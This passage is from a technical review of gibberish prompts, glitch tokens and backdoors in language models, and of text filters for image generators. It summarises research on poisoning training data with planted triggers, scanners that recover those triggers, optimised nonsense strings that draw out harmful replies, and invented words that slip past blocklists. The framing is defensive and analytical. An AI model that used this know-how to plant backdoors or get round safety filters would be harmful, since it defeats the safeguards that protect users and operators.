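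Repaired tokens can still cause errors. GlitchPatch raised accuracy on prompts with faulty tokens from 45% to 68% in tests of answering questions about named things, copying exactly and completing identifiers in code. About 5% of the faulty tokens in Qwen3.8-27B have no alternative split. The stored replacements fit only one version of a model, and rebuilding them took up to about two hours on eight A100 processors.

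Under-training explains garbled answers and failures to copy better than it explains a string that always produces images of birds, because an embedding that training has barely changed has had little chance to become associated with anything specific.

### Effects without encoded meaning

Some strings may change a model's behaviour without standing for anything. They might alter how long the model reasons before it answers, for example, or which option it picks when it's unsure. The gibberish experiment of Batorski and colleagues is relevant here because it compares gibberish with readable prompts for the same goals. The figures for Qwen3.5-27B on the science questions of GPQA are:

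| Goal of the prompt | Readable prompts | Gibberish prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54.4% | 55.2% |
| Wrong answers | 72.2% | 63.3% |
| Option A | 99.7% | 56.7% |

Most GPQA scores in the study are multiples of 1.11 points, or averages of such multiples over three runs, which suggests that the test had about 90 questions. With so few questions, the standard error of a score near 55% is about 5 points. The difference in correct answers is less than one question, which is too small to be meaningful. The gap for wrong answers is eight questions, which could be partly due to chance. The gap for option A is about 39 questions and is certainly real.

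The study claims that gibberish does as well as readable text at the first two goals, but this is false in half of the comparisons, and the eight-question gap is the largest exception. Batorski and colleagues also understate how well ordinary prompting works on Llama-3.2-1B. Their column for the best standard prompt lists an accuracy of 28.9%, but another standard prompt reached 40.0% in their own main results. Gibberish reached 29.3%, slightly above the listed figure but well below 40.0%.

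For Qwen3.5-27B, though, the gain in accuracy looks real. The best standard prompt got 37 of 90 questions right (41.1%), while the gibberish prompts averaged about 50 (55%). But the random characters may not have caused the gain, because these prompts also contained a few English words, and the experiment didn't test those words alone. If the words alone also reached 55%, the random characters would have contributed nothing.

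The failure with option A fits the idea that a specific instruction needs text with a meaning. Batorski and colleagues had told the model that wrote the readable prompts for this goal to hint at the first option, with phrases like "the initial path is the only path". A language model can connect "initial" with "first", but random characters offer no such connection. Gibberish still led to option A more than twice as often as an even spread over four options would. Without a figure for the English words alone, it's impossible to tell how much of this came from the model's existing tendency to choose option A.

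A defender can separate these possibilities with three changes to the prompt:

1. Replace the nonsense with other nonsense of the same length and appearance. If the effect stays, the particular string carries no meaning that matters.
2. Remove the nonsense and keep any readable words. If the effect stays, the nonsense wasn't needed.
3. In a multiple-choice task, shuffle the options. If the model still picks A, the string influences the position. If its choice moves with the text of one option, the string probably favours that content.

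### Readable words inside the noise

Much apparent gibberish contains words a patient reader can pick out. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for garbled prompts that made a model respond as it did to a normal one. The garbled twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" contained "aerate soil" intact and "ways" with a few letters attached. A person could guess what the prompt was about, though not every detail.

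They measured how well a twin imitated its original with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = average of [ ln P(reply given the original) − ln P(reply given the twin) ]

The average runs over replies that the model produces for the original prompt, and a value of 0 means that both prompts lead to exactly the same distribution of replies. For a prompt about the formation of stars, the garbled twin had a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4, given only the replies and asked to guess the prompt, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. Typical replies were therefore about 80 times less probable under the twin than under the original, and about 12 million times less probable under the readable question. These factors apply to whole replies, so small differences at each token add up. A garbled prompt can thus match the original's distribution of replies more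 closely than a sensible question on the same topic does.

The twins also worked on other models of the time. Melamed and colleagues ran 100 twins from the open model Vicuna on other models and had GPT-4 grade the replies. GPT-4 gave its top grade to 75 replies from Gemini Pro and 62 from GPT-4 itself, but only 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. This doesn't show that the models share a hidden language, because any model that knows English can use readable words in a twin, such as "aerate soil".

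Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied 208 optimised strings of ten tokens, each of which made the language model Pythia-6.9B continue with a particular harmless sentence. They first deleted tokens from each string as long as the continuation stayed the same. They could shorten 73% of the strings, usually by two or three tokens. The deleted tokens were probably there only because the search had to produce ten tokens.

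Then they replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Some had hundreds of unrelated substitutes and seemed to act as filler. Others had only a few, often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". The last token was almost impossible to replace, and it often led naturally into the continuation, as an ordinary phrase would. In one example, a string containing "autoimmune" and "antibodies" led to "attack the body's own tissues."

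The four researchers also marked by eye which tokens they thought mattered. The tokens they marked had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest, so people can partly read such strings, at least when they already know the output. Deleting and replacing tokens is slow, but it needs no access to a model's internals and gives a defender a short list of the tokens that cause the output.

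Keywords only partly explain why nonsense prompts work. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* compares plain text, the same words shuffled with exclamation marks inserted, and noisy strings found by a search. Five models not used in the search answered questions about invented facts, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew. They averaged 98% correct with plain text, 54% with the shuffled words and 80% with the noisy strings. On simple arithmetic problems, the averages were 88%, 27% and 54%. The search had found something more helpful to the models than a random order, even though the noisy strings look worse to a human reader.

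According to the study, the models pick out the relevant words and work out how they belong together. When the researchers removed single tokens from the noisy arithmetic problems, Llama-3-8B's internal state usually changed most if the token also occurred in the plain version. The model's internal embeddings of the noisy and plain versions also became much more similar once it had read the question that followed, which suggests that the question helps it sort out the words. The researchers admit that their strings inevitably keep words from the original. When they excluded those words from the search, the results were much worse.

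A defender should look for readable words or fragments in a nonsense prompt before assuming that it is written in a secret code. If the prompt works because of recognizable keywords, removing them may stop it from working, and a language model may be able to restate it in plain words that a prompt filter can check. These methods are much less promising for an invented word like "uccoisegeljaros", which has no separate keyword to remove.

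### Matching the cause to a repair

A defender can start with the easiest tests, which are reading the string for keywords, asking the model to repeat it, and swapping parts of it. Measuring embeddings or forcing the string to split into different tokens requires access to the text encoder or the model. If the tests rule out all of the explanations, the defender should consider whether someone planted the string during training.

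| Possible cause | Test | Result that counts against it | Suitable repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments of real words | Replace one fragment at a time, and build new words from the same fragments | The effect survives without the fragments, or the new words do nothing | Check the finished picture, since blocking one word leaves its many relatives |
| Overall look of the string | Try new strings with the same look and no shared fragments | The new strings give unrelated results | Check the finished picture, and include such words in filter tests |
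| Closeness in the encoder | Rank the supposed meaning among many nouns, and compare variants of the string | The meaning ranks no higher than it does for control strings, or closer variants work no better | Add a filter that uses the generator's own embeddings |
| Under-trained token | Ask for an exact repetition, then give the model another split of the same text | The model repeats the string correctly, or the fault remains with every split | Replace the token with a tested split; in the next model, match the tokeniser's data to the training data |
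| Readable words in the noise | Delete and replace tokens one at a time | Unrelated substitutes work equally well in every position | Restate the prompt in plain language before filtering it |
| Change in answering habits | Swap the nonsense, remove it, and shuffle the answer options | Only this exact string works, and the model follows the content of an option | Fix the answer format, vary the order of options and compare the answers |

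## Finding and removing strings that act like backdoors

If none of those tests explains why a string works, the defender has to consider that somebody planted it. An attacker already knows a planted trigger and may be waiting to use it, and disabling it may solve the problem. If nobody planted the string, it isn't evidence of an attacker, but the model probably reacts to many others like it, so disabling that one achieves little.

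### How a backdoor gets into a model

Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, so an attacker can implant a backdoor by publishing poisoned examples there that pair a trigger with the response the attacker wants. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents this takes. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents trained a model to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

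The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but the researchers saw no success with 100. They measured the effect by the perplexity of the text a model wrote after the trigger. Perplexity rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means noticeably worse text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the backdoor. A defender therefore can't assume that a huge training set protects a model.

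The same held for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests followed by a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

But they didn't show that 250 web pages can put a working backdoor into a finished chat model, because they didn't give the models poisoned in pretraining realistic safety training. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed with the rest, but three test cases were too few to establish the pattern. They write that earlier studies disagree on whether backdoors survive later training.

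### Exact and fuzzy triggers

Whether a slightly altered trigger still works seems to depend on the model. Souly and colleagues tried phrases that looked similar to their triggers, and the models mostly behaved normally. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat one hateful sentence in response to a five-token string, then tested random selections of those tokens. In a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and in one case the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B reacted often when at least three tokens were present, and Phi-4-mini reacted much less. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes models that produced harmful responses even when other words replaced the trigger.

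Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or training method. A fuzzy trigger helps the defender, who only has to find part of it. But the researchers warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to find.

### Recovering a planted trigger

Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, shortened the search by exploiting the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. Their scanner works in four steps:

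1. It gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for picking the next token. Some of the output repeats training examples, including the trigger.
2. It collects fragments that recur in this output.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score.
4. It takes the ten best fragments and checks whether any of them changes the model's replies drastically.

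The score combines three quantities, with weights γ, δ and ζ:

score = average over questions of [ γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the usual reply ]

Attention is the weight the model gives to the fragment's tokens while it processes the question. It is low for a trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, and it falls when a trigger forces one particular reply. The reply that the model gives without the fragment also becomes improbable. The full version of the score includes small corrections for empty and repetitive replies. The fragment with the lowest score is the most likely trigger.

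The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose trigger produced a fixed hateful reply and five of six whose trigger produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. In one of the insecure-code models, it found a string that didn't resemble the planted trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure code.

Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a serious problem with false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have a 5.5% chance of passing all 13. If ten models in a public collection of 10,000 had backdoors, the scanner would flag about nine of them, along with 100 clean models if its false alarm rate were 1%. It also returns the suspect string, so a person can test it. If the string does change a clean model's replies, the result is still useful because the defender has found a trigger that nobody planted.

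The scanner's search needs no knowledge of the attacker's goal, but its final check has to measure a particular change in the model's output, so Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner needs no such knowledge is only partly true. They measured how similar the replies were to one another to detect the hateful sentence, and used a code-security tool to detect insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that slants answers about politics would need another measure. The scanner also needs the model's weights and works only on models that write text. An image generator's text encoder only produces numbers, so the scanner can't get it to repeat a poisoned caption.

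The scanner's main assumption may fail even for language models. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorised examples in a model they had backdoored themselves. Their own method doesn't depend on memorisation. It trains a second model, assumed to be clean, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to copy the suspect model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. Since ordinary prompts hardly ever contain the trigger, the copy doesn't acquire the hidden behaviour. The defender then runs a larger set of prompts through both models and examines those whose activations differ most.

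Haselhorst and colleagues graded the top ten of 518 groups of prompts on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most relevant groups came first. A backdoor that reacted to gushing about Harry Potter scored 0.74, compared with 0.01 for a random order. A model with a fixed string as its trigger scored only 0.34, perhaps because few ordinary prompts resemble an odd string. Two other models with fixed triggers scored about 0.7 to 0.8, but those triggers made the models comply with harmful requests, and the grading also counted prompts related to that behaviour. All these scores may be somewhat too high, because the researchers manually added a few groups close to the triggers.

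A defender often has no clean model to compare with. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, released about 800 backdoored models for testing detection in this situation. The defender has the weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and doesn't know whether anyone poisoned the model. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to triggers that consist of a meaning, such as the year being 2028, instead of a fixed string. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Finding a working trigger is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but finding none is only weak evidence that a model is clean.

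### Gibberish that reproduces a chosen text

If nobody planted a trigger, the model has no poisoned examples to leak, so the defender can only search for inputs that have a particular effect. In 2024, Cherepanova and Zou searched for strings that would make a model produce 800 target texts: 200 each from Wikipedia articles, news headlines, company emails and a collection of toxic sentences. A string counted as successful only if the model's reply contained the target word for word.

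| Model | Wikipedia | News | Emails | Toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

These results are for models from 2023, and they depended on the target text. For targets of up to ten tokens, the search succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on the smaller Llama 2. For targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20% and 10%, respectively. The search also did better on collections of text to which the models assigned higher probability. When the targets were random tokens, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, so the introduction's claim that gibberish can produce "any" response is too strong. But allowing longer strings raised the rate on Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67% for Llama 2, so the percentages in the table aren't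 upper limits.

The testers already had every text that they got the models to reproduce, so the success rates don't measure how often gibberish can extract dangerous knowledge. An attacker learns nothing by making a model print a sentence they already have, whatever it is about. The output can still cause harm if it embarrasses the company that runs the model or if other software acts on it.

### Does alignment training fail on gibberish?

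The table alone only weakly supports Cherepanova and Zou's view that alignment training doesn't carry over to unusual inputs, because the toxic sentences may have been shorter or more probable. For Vicuna-13B, the gap between toxic and Wikipedia sentences is only six points, with a standard error of about four.

Another of their measurements makes a better case. They calculated how probable each target was after a gibberish prompt and after a plain request to repeat the sentence. Converted into typical probabilities per token, the results are:

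| Model | Wikipedia, plain request | Toxic, plain request | Wikipedia, gibberish | Toxic, gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 91% | 78% | 77% | 84% |
| Vicuna-13B | 96% | 86% | 82% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 15% | 8% | 55% | 62% |
| Llama 2 13B | 21% | 11% | 59% | 64% |

All four models gave the toxic sentences a lower probability than the Wikipedia sentences after a plain request, but a higher one after gibberish. Each sentence has the same length in both cases, so length can't easily explain the reversal. Alignment training presumably made toxic text less likely after a plain request, but that effect wasn't visible after gibberish. Llama 2's low figures in the plain-request columns matter less, because a chat model that starts with "Sure, here it is" lowers the probability of any target.

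However, the search had selected these gibberish prompts for making the target text probable. Strings of random tokens are just as unusual, and the models typically replied that such strings made no sense. The results therefore show that these models' alignment training didn't withstand a search aimed directly at its weak points, but not that it fails on unusual inputs in general. To separate these claims, researchers could run the same search on a model before and after alignment training, and could also run it with only readable prompts allowed. If readable prompts proved just as effective, gibberish as such wouldn't be the problem.

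### Forgotten texts and fragile strings

The same search can sometimes recover material that developers have trained a model to forget. Cherepanova and Zou wrote down 60 facts from the Harry Potter books and looked for strings that made Llama 2 7B state them. They succeeded for 66% of the facts with the ordinary model and 36% with a version that other researchers had trained to forget the books. The drop is too large to be chance, so this kind of training made the text harder to reproduce, but not impossible.

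However, it doesn't show that the second model still knew the remaining 36%, because the search could also have made the model produce sentences it had never learned. A good control would be to run the same search on 60 invented facts written in the same style. If it succeeded for 36% of those as well, the original result would not be evidence of leftover knowledge.

All of these strings were fragile. Changing one token broke most of them, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Rearranging at least four tokens broke over 95%. For the Llama 2 models, removing the punctuation disabled 97%. Fragility doesn't prevent an attack by itself, because an attacker can copy the string exactly. But it helps a defender who alters the input before the model reads it, and it makes users unlikely to type such a string by accident.

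### Gibberish that leads to a harmful reply

A more serious test searches for strings using only the opening of a harmful reply as the target, and leaves the model to write the rest. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (Rando and Vaiter, 2026) reports this test for 50 harmful behaviours on four older models with about 7 billion parameters each. The search repeatedly changed a string at random and kept the changes that made the chosen opening more probable. The strings contained no readable request.

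| Model | Success rate | Mean number of evaluations for a success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 52% | 49,000 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 62% | 34,000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 38,000 |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 18,000 |

With 50 targets per model, the first three success rates could differ by chance, but Mistral's lead is too large for that. The number of evaluations varied greatly between targets, with a standard deviation close to or above the mean. The means also leave out failed searches, so the average number of evaluations needed to get a working string was higher than the table shows.

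Rando and Vaiter counted the best reply from anywhere in a search, which makes success more likely. Another language model judged the replies, and an attack succeeded if any one reply got full marks for both harmfulness and fitting the target. A judge that wrongly gave full marks to one reply in 1,000 would pass at least one bad reply in 63% of searches that produced 1,000 different replies. The success rate therefore measures how often a search produced at least one reply that the judge accepted, not how often a finished string works for a user who sends it once.

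The search also had access to the probabilities that the model gave to the target text, which users of an ordinary chat service don't see. The researchers inserted the tokens directly in place of the user's message. Someone who typed the same characters might get different tokens, and the string might then stop working. Rando and Vaiter state that they aren't proposing a realistic threat model or a better attack. An attacker with this much access could more easily have added gibberish to a readable request. The researchers note that earlier work reached 100% on the same set of behaviours this way, with far fewer evaluations.

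Even so, their experiment is more worrying than getting a model to reproduce known sentences, because the search supplied only the opening and the model wrote the rest. Meaningless text could still elicit harmful replies from these four models despite their alignment training. Rando and Vaiter leave open whether the same is true of larger or better-defended models.

### Is "natural backdoor" the right name?

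Rando and Vaiter call such strings natural backdoors. They found that the models gave them an extremely low probability and took this as evidence that the strings are rare token combinations that acquired their effect during training. The low probability shows that the strings are rare, but not that training stored them or linked them to a harmful reply. Random tokens are just as improbable and usually have no special effect.

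If training had stored a string, the model should assign it a higher probability than noise. Bullwinkel and colleagues could build their scanner because poisoned models repeat their triggers without being prompted for them. The perplexity result is therefore, if anything, slight evidence against calling these strings backdoors.

A simpler explanation is that there are so many possible inputs that some may well make a model begin a reply in almost any fluent way, even if no example in the training data connected those tokens with that reply. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ strings of 100 tokens, the length that Rando and Vaiter used, and alignment training covers only a tiny fraction of them. On this view, the strings that act like backdoors are ordinary adversarial examples. Rando and Vaiter themselves remark that "natural backdoors are not backdoors" in a comparison with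 earlier work.

There would be better evidence for calling a string a backdoor if several searches that started from different strings arrived at the same tokens, if one string worked on separate models trained on the same data, or if it produced the attention pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw with planted triggers. The bird string from DALL-E 2 is a better candidate than the optimised strings, because nobody searched for a string that draws birds and it worked in several different prompts. But if it worked because it contained fragments of the names of bird families, the model was applying something it had learned about real words.

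The name matters in practice because "backdoor" suggests a single hole that someone can close. "Optimised string" is more accurate for strings found by a search, so the comparison below uses that term.

| | Implanted backdoor | Optimised string that nobody planted |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Poisoned training examples | A search on the finished model |
| Who knows the string | The attacker, from the start | Nobody until someone finds it |
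| Reliability | Close to 100% when the implant succeeds; some models also react to altered triggers | Predictable only in exactly the form found; one changed token usually breaks it |
| What an audit can recover | Often the trigger or a working part of it, if the model memorised it | Some working strings, but no complete list |
| Effect of blocking the string | May stop the attack, unless altered triggers also work | Leaves all the others |

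A defender who already has a suspicious string can look for signs that someone planted it. If the string works on a fine-tuned model but not on the model it came from, the fine-tuning data is the obvious place to look. A defender with access to the training data can count how often the string appears. A string that appears hundreds of times next to the same odd response is suspicious, given that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the 2025 experiments. Not finding the string doesn't rule out planting, though. Souly and colleagues mention a study in which researchers taught a model responses to particular prompts without ever including those prompts in the training data.

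### Removing a planted backdoor

For someone who finds a planted trigger in a downloaded model, the safest choice is usually to switch to another model. A developer who has to keep the model needs to remove the behaviour, and ordinary safety training may not be enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite 2024 experiments in which backdoors survived safety training and training against adversarial inputs made them harder to detect.

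*Backdoor Collapse* (2026) presents a method for weakening backdoors whose triggers are unknown. It first plants additional backdoors with known triggers, which draws the model's internal representations of the unknown backdoors towards those of the planted ones. It then trains the model to respond normally to the known triggers, which also weakens the unknown backdoors. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%, and performance on ordinary tasks stayed within 0.5% of the original.

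The method might also work on optimised strings. Cherepanova and Zou found that successful strings formed a cluster inside Llama 2, separate from both ordinary prompts and random tokens. If developers could train the model to treat that whole region as meaningless, they wouldn't need to find every string. This is speculation, and a new search might find strings outside the cluster.

A developer can also try to suppress a backdoor by switching off part of the model, but the part that best indicates a trigger is not always the right one to switch off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that continued English text in French or German when it contained a fixed trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into separate features. Some features indicated almost perfectly whether the trigger was present but didn't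 necessarily control the change of language. Removing other features suppressed the change.

### Training on nonsense inputs

Rando and Vaiter suggest dealing with strings that nobody planted by including them in alignment training, so that the model learns not to answer them with harmful text. The developer would search for strings, pair each one with a harmless reply, such as a request to rephrase, and train the model on the pairs. Rando and Vaiter didn't test this, and there is reason to expect only partial success, because the trained model might handle those strings correctly and still react to others. The developer would therefore need to run new searches on the trained model, with targets that weren't used in training and preferably with a different search method.

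Finding the training strings would also take a lot of computation. At the average for Llama 2, 1,000 successful searches would take about 34 million evaluations, not counting failures, and the developer would have to repeat the searches for each round of training. The training would probably also make the model reject harmless messages that can look like noise, such as product codes, program errors, rare languages and badly misspelt questions. A developer should measure how many of these the model answers before and after the training.

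The closest measured result is the Harry Potter experiment, in which training a model to forget a subject cut the success rate of new searches for nonsense prompts from 66% to 36%. The training targeted the content of replies and included no gibberish, which suggests that making a text less probable also makes it harder to elicit with nonsense. This may be more efficient than training a model against bad inputs one at a time, though over a third of the searches still succeeded.

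### Repairing under-trained tokens

When an under-trained token causes a fault, repairing the token takes much less compute than retraining the model. GlitchPatch stores a better split for each faulty token, which fixed most of them without changing normal tokens, but deleting merge rules did more harm than good.

Further training on text that contains the faulty tokens should also help in principle, because it would give their embeddings a meaning. But a few artificial sentences could teach the model something wrong about a rare name. A developer could instead remove such tokens from the vocabulary before training the next model.

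These repairs would do little against optimised strings, because a search can build those from well-trained tokens and would avoid any tokens that no longer help after a repair. Repair is worthwhile for reliability, such as stopping a support assistant from confusing "fortawesome" with a game, but developers shouldn't count it as protection against deliberate attacks.

### Training a model to recover its input

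Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025), in *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, tried to make models more robust from the start. In their method, a language model learns not only to predict the next token but also to work in the other direction and reconstruct its input from the output. The reconstruction uses gradients, numbers that show how a small change in each input token's embedding would affect the model's error. The training minimises

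total error = error in predicting the next token + λ × error in reconstructing the input

where λ sets the weight of the second task; the researchers used 2. The hope is that a model that can recover its input will tie its output more closely to what the input says, so that meaningless text can't easily stand in for a sensible prompt.

They trained very small models, with three layers and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, on simple children's stories. Then they ran an automated search for nonsense that led to the same continuation as a real opening. The table shows the ordinary model and three of the six variants they tested. Lower perplexity on normal stories is better.

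| Model | Successful searches | Perplexity on normal stories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.9% | 4.83 |
| Reconstruct every token (best at recovering text) | 82.8% | 5.08 |
| Reconstruct only the first token | 85.0% | 8.41 |
| Reconstruct hidden tokens | 0.8% | 5.79 |

The variant that was best at recovering text reduced successful searches by 13 points, but more than four out of five still succeeded. In a separate test, it recovered only 22.5% of the original words, compared with 20.9% for the ordinary model, so it's doubtful that a better grasp of the input explains the reduction. This variant raised perplexity by about 5%. Gabrielli and colleagues say that the method doesn't harm ordinary writing, which is nearly true of this variant but not of the one with a perplexity of 8.41, whose stories were noticeably confused.

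The variant with 0.8% is the most interesting and the least trustworthy. Gabrielli and colleagues repeated the training and got the same result, but couldn't explain it. This variant recovered just 2.9% of the original words, far less than the ordinary model, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Their search uses gradients to choose which tokens to try. Perhaps the training made the gradients useless as a guide without removing the strings that an attacker could find another way. A random search without gradients, like Rando and Vaiter's, would test this. If it succeeded about as often as on the ordinary model, the training would have stopped one search method and left the weakness in place.

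## Checking whether the filter and the generator read a prompt alike

None of these training methods removes every working string, so an image service still depends on its prompt filter, which has to predict from the text what the generator will draw. If the two respond to a word differently, the generator can produce a forbidden picture even though both are working as designed.

### A service that forbids birds

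Suppose an image service forbids pictures of birds, and its blocklist contains "bird", "sparrow", "owl" and several hundred other names. A user enters Millière's invented word "uccoisegeljaros". The blocklist has no entry for it, so the prompt passes. The generator's text encoder turns the word into numbers close to those for "bird", because it consists of pieces of real words for birds, and a bird appears. (DALL-E 2 did draw birds for this word, but the closeness in the encoder is an assumption of the example.)

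Fixing only the filter or only the generator would be hard, because the prompt contains no listed word and the generator is supposed to handle odd spellings. The mistake was to use a list of whole words to predict the behaviour of a model that works with word fragments and numbers.

The filter can also reject a prompt that would produce an acceptable picture. It rejects "A bird's-eye view of Chicago" because the phrase contains a listed word, although the picture would show only buildings. The generator may also add gulls to a picture of a fishing harbour at dawn, even though the prompt has no hidden meaning.

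Daras and Dimakis warned in 2022 that gibberish might pass text filters. They conjectured that their strings were adversarial examples for CLIP, DALL-E 2's text encoder, and wondered whether Google's Imagen, which used a language model instead of CLIP, had a similar vocabulary. Millière thought their strings posed little risk because their method could not reliably find a string for a chosen subject. He was more worried about his own hybrid words, which people can compose for almost any subject and use in an English sentence. In his prompt for a lizard eating a butterfly, "eidelucertlagarzard eating a maripofarterling", the only ordinary words are "eating" and "a". *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) reports that later automated searches got past the filters of existing image generators.

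### How filters handle an unknown word

A blocklist of bird names permits every word it doesn't contain, including any bird the operator forgot and any invented, misspelt or foreign word that the generator connects with birds. A filter that rejected all unknown words would also reject many names and typing errors.

A trained text classifier scores every prompt, even one containing unfamiliar words. It splits an unknown word into tokens and computes whether the text resembles the permitted or the forbidden examples from its training. But its tokeniser may split the word in different places from the generator's, and even the same fragments may have different associations in the two models. A classifier trained only on English might not associate "uccoisegeljaros" with birds, and might therefore permit it.

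Operators also tend to choose small classifiers because users have to wait for the check. In *InGuard* (2026), a team at Alibaba argues that the limited capacity of compact encoders such as BERT makes these filters less accurate. A larger language model would be more accurate but slower and more expensive, and it would still be separate from the generator.

A third type of filter uses the generator's own text encoder. In its simplest form, it measures the cosine similarity between the prompt and each forbidden concept and blocks the prompt if any value is above a threshold. This can catch an invented word, but the rest of the prompt can dilute the result. In the toy encoder from earlier, "bird" was (1, 2, 2), the nonsense string was (2, 1, 2) and "teapot" was (2, −2, 1). The string's similarity to "bird" was 0.89, so a filter with a threshold of 0.7 would block it. Now suppose the prompt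 asks for the string beside a teapot, and the filter adds the two embeddings to get (4, −1, 3). The similarity to "bird" becomes

(4 × 1 − 1 × 2 + 3 × 2) / (5.10 × 3) = 8 / 15.3 = 0.52

and the prompt passes, although the generator may still draw the bird next to the teapot. A threshold of 0.5 would catch it, but would also block more harmless prompts.

Liu and colleagues dealt with this by training a small extra layer that gives more weight to the tokens relevant to each concept. They used pairs of similar sentences, such as "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed". The training moved the first towards the concept "murder" and the second away from it. Their filter blocks a prompt if

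1 − cosine similarity (concept, prompt) < γ

for at least one concept on the list, where γ is the threshold. The operator can add a concept without retraining the filter. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained it on 578 concepts and kept 145 others for the evaluation. They also tested synonyms, and prompts in which an automated search had replaced the forbidden word. A survey from the same year, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), describes the filter as effective against both ordinary harmful prompts and adversarial ones on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator.

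Newer defences use more than a single similarity score. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) compares the prompt with a stored set of concept embeddings in a space trained for that comparison. It then removes only the matching part of the picture, so if birds were blocked, a prompt for a bird on a fence would give an empty fence. This also gives attackers less feedback than refusing the prompt, since they can learn something about where the boundary is from every refusal.

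The Alibaba team trained a classifier on the generator's embeddings to grade prompts as unsafe, risky or benign. The system blocks unsafe prompts, alters the embeddings of risky ones to steer them towards a harmless picture, and leaves benign ones unchanged. Combined with a check during generation, the system reached a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% on five open generators, at least as good as separate filters before and after generation. But the team derived the test prompts from real pictures and wrote them in ordinary English and Chinese, so the result is little evidence of how well the system handles invented words.

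Using the same encoder for the filter and the generator reduces the mismatch between them but does not remove it. The classifier in *InGuard* uses the average of the prompt's token embeddings, while the generator uses the individual embeddings. A classifier's training data may also contain nothing similar to a nonsense string, even if the encoder places the string close to "bird".

A language model used as a filter might work out what an unknown word means. If it knows Italian, French, German and Spanish, it could recognise the pieces of "uccoisegeljaros" and refuse the request, but it could also mistake the word for a place name. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that prompts optimised against the generator's text encoder could also pass language-model filters, because their wording looked innocent.

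A language model can also rewrite the request. GuardT2I, one of the methods in the 2024 survey, turns ungrammatical adversarial prompts into natural sentences and then applies a blocklist and a classifier. Whether this prevents a mismatch between the filter and the generator depends on which text the generator receives. Suppose the language model misreads "uccoisegeljaros" as a decorative pattern, and the filter allows it. If the generator then receives the original prompt, it draws a bird. If it receives only the rewritten text, it never processes the invented word and draws a pattern, which may not be what the user wanted.

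*DiSCO* (2026) criticises defences that work only on the text because they ignore what the system generates. It proposes querying the system to guide how a prompt is rewritten, while keeping the new prompt close in meaning to the original. This requirement could cause trouble with invented words. If the encoder that measures closeness places "uccoisegeljaros" near "bird", a rewritten prompt that stays close to the original may still produce a bird.

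### What current services do

Developers have changed both the generators and the filters since 2022. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as "embedded natively" in the company's language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) is the model card for another system of this kind, which takes in and produces both text and pictures. In such systems, the model that processes the conversation also makes the picture, so its knowledge of languages can affect the result directly. That knowledge doesn't necessarily extend to the filters around the model.

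| System | Checks on the request | Checks on the result |
|---|---|---|
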